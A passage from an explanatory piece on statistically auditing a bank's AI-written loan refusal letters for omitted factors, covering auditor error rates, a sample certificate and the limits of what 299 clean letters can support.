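The auditor's own mistakes weaken the result too. If the auditor notices only 80% of omissions, the formula becomes (1 − 0.8*p*)ⁿ, and the 5% limit requires 74 clean letters instead of 59.

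### What a certificate could state

A certificate for the bank could then read:

"In November 2026 we drew 299 refusals at random from all those the bank sent that year. We changed ten inputs chosen by the regulator, one at a time, and ran each version 100 times. When a change moved the approval rate by 14 percentage points or more, we repeated the test with 1,000 fresh runs of each version. No letter omitted a factor whose effect we confirmed. This certificate lapses if the bank changes its model, its instructions to the model or the way it writes its letters."

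The certificate does not support a limit of exactly 1%. With 100 runs of each version, the first test would have only about an 80% chance of catching an input that moved approvals by 20 points. For effects of that size, 299 clean letters support an omission rate below about 1.25%. Smaller effects could be more common, and the auditor did not test pairs of inputs. A baker's lawyer could use these details to argue that the bank should have tested more inputs or run the model more often.
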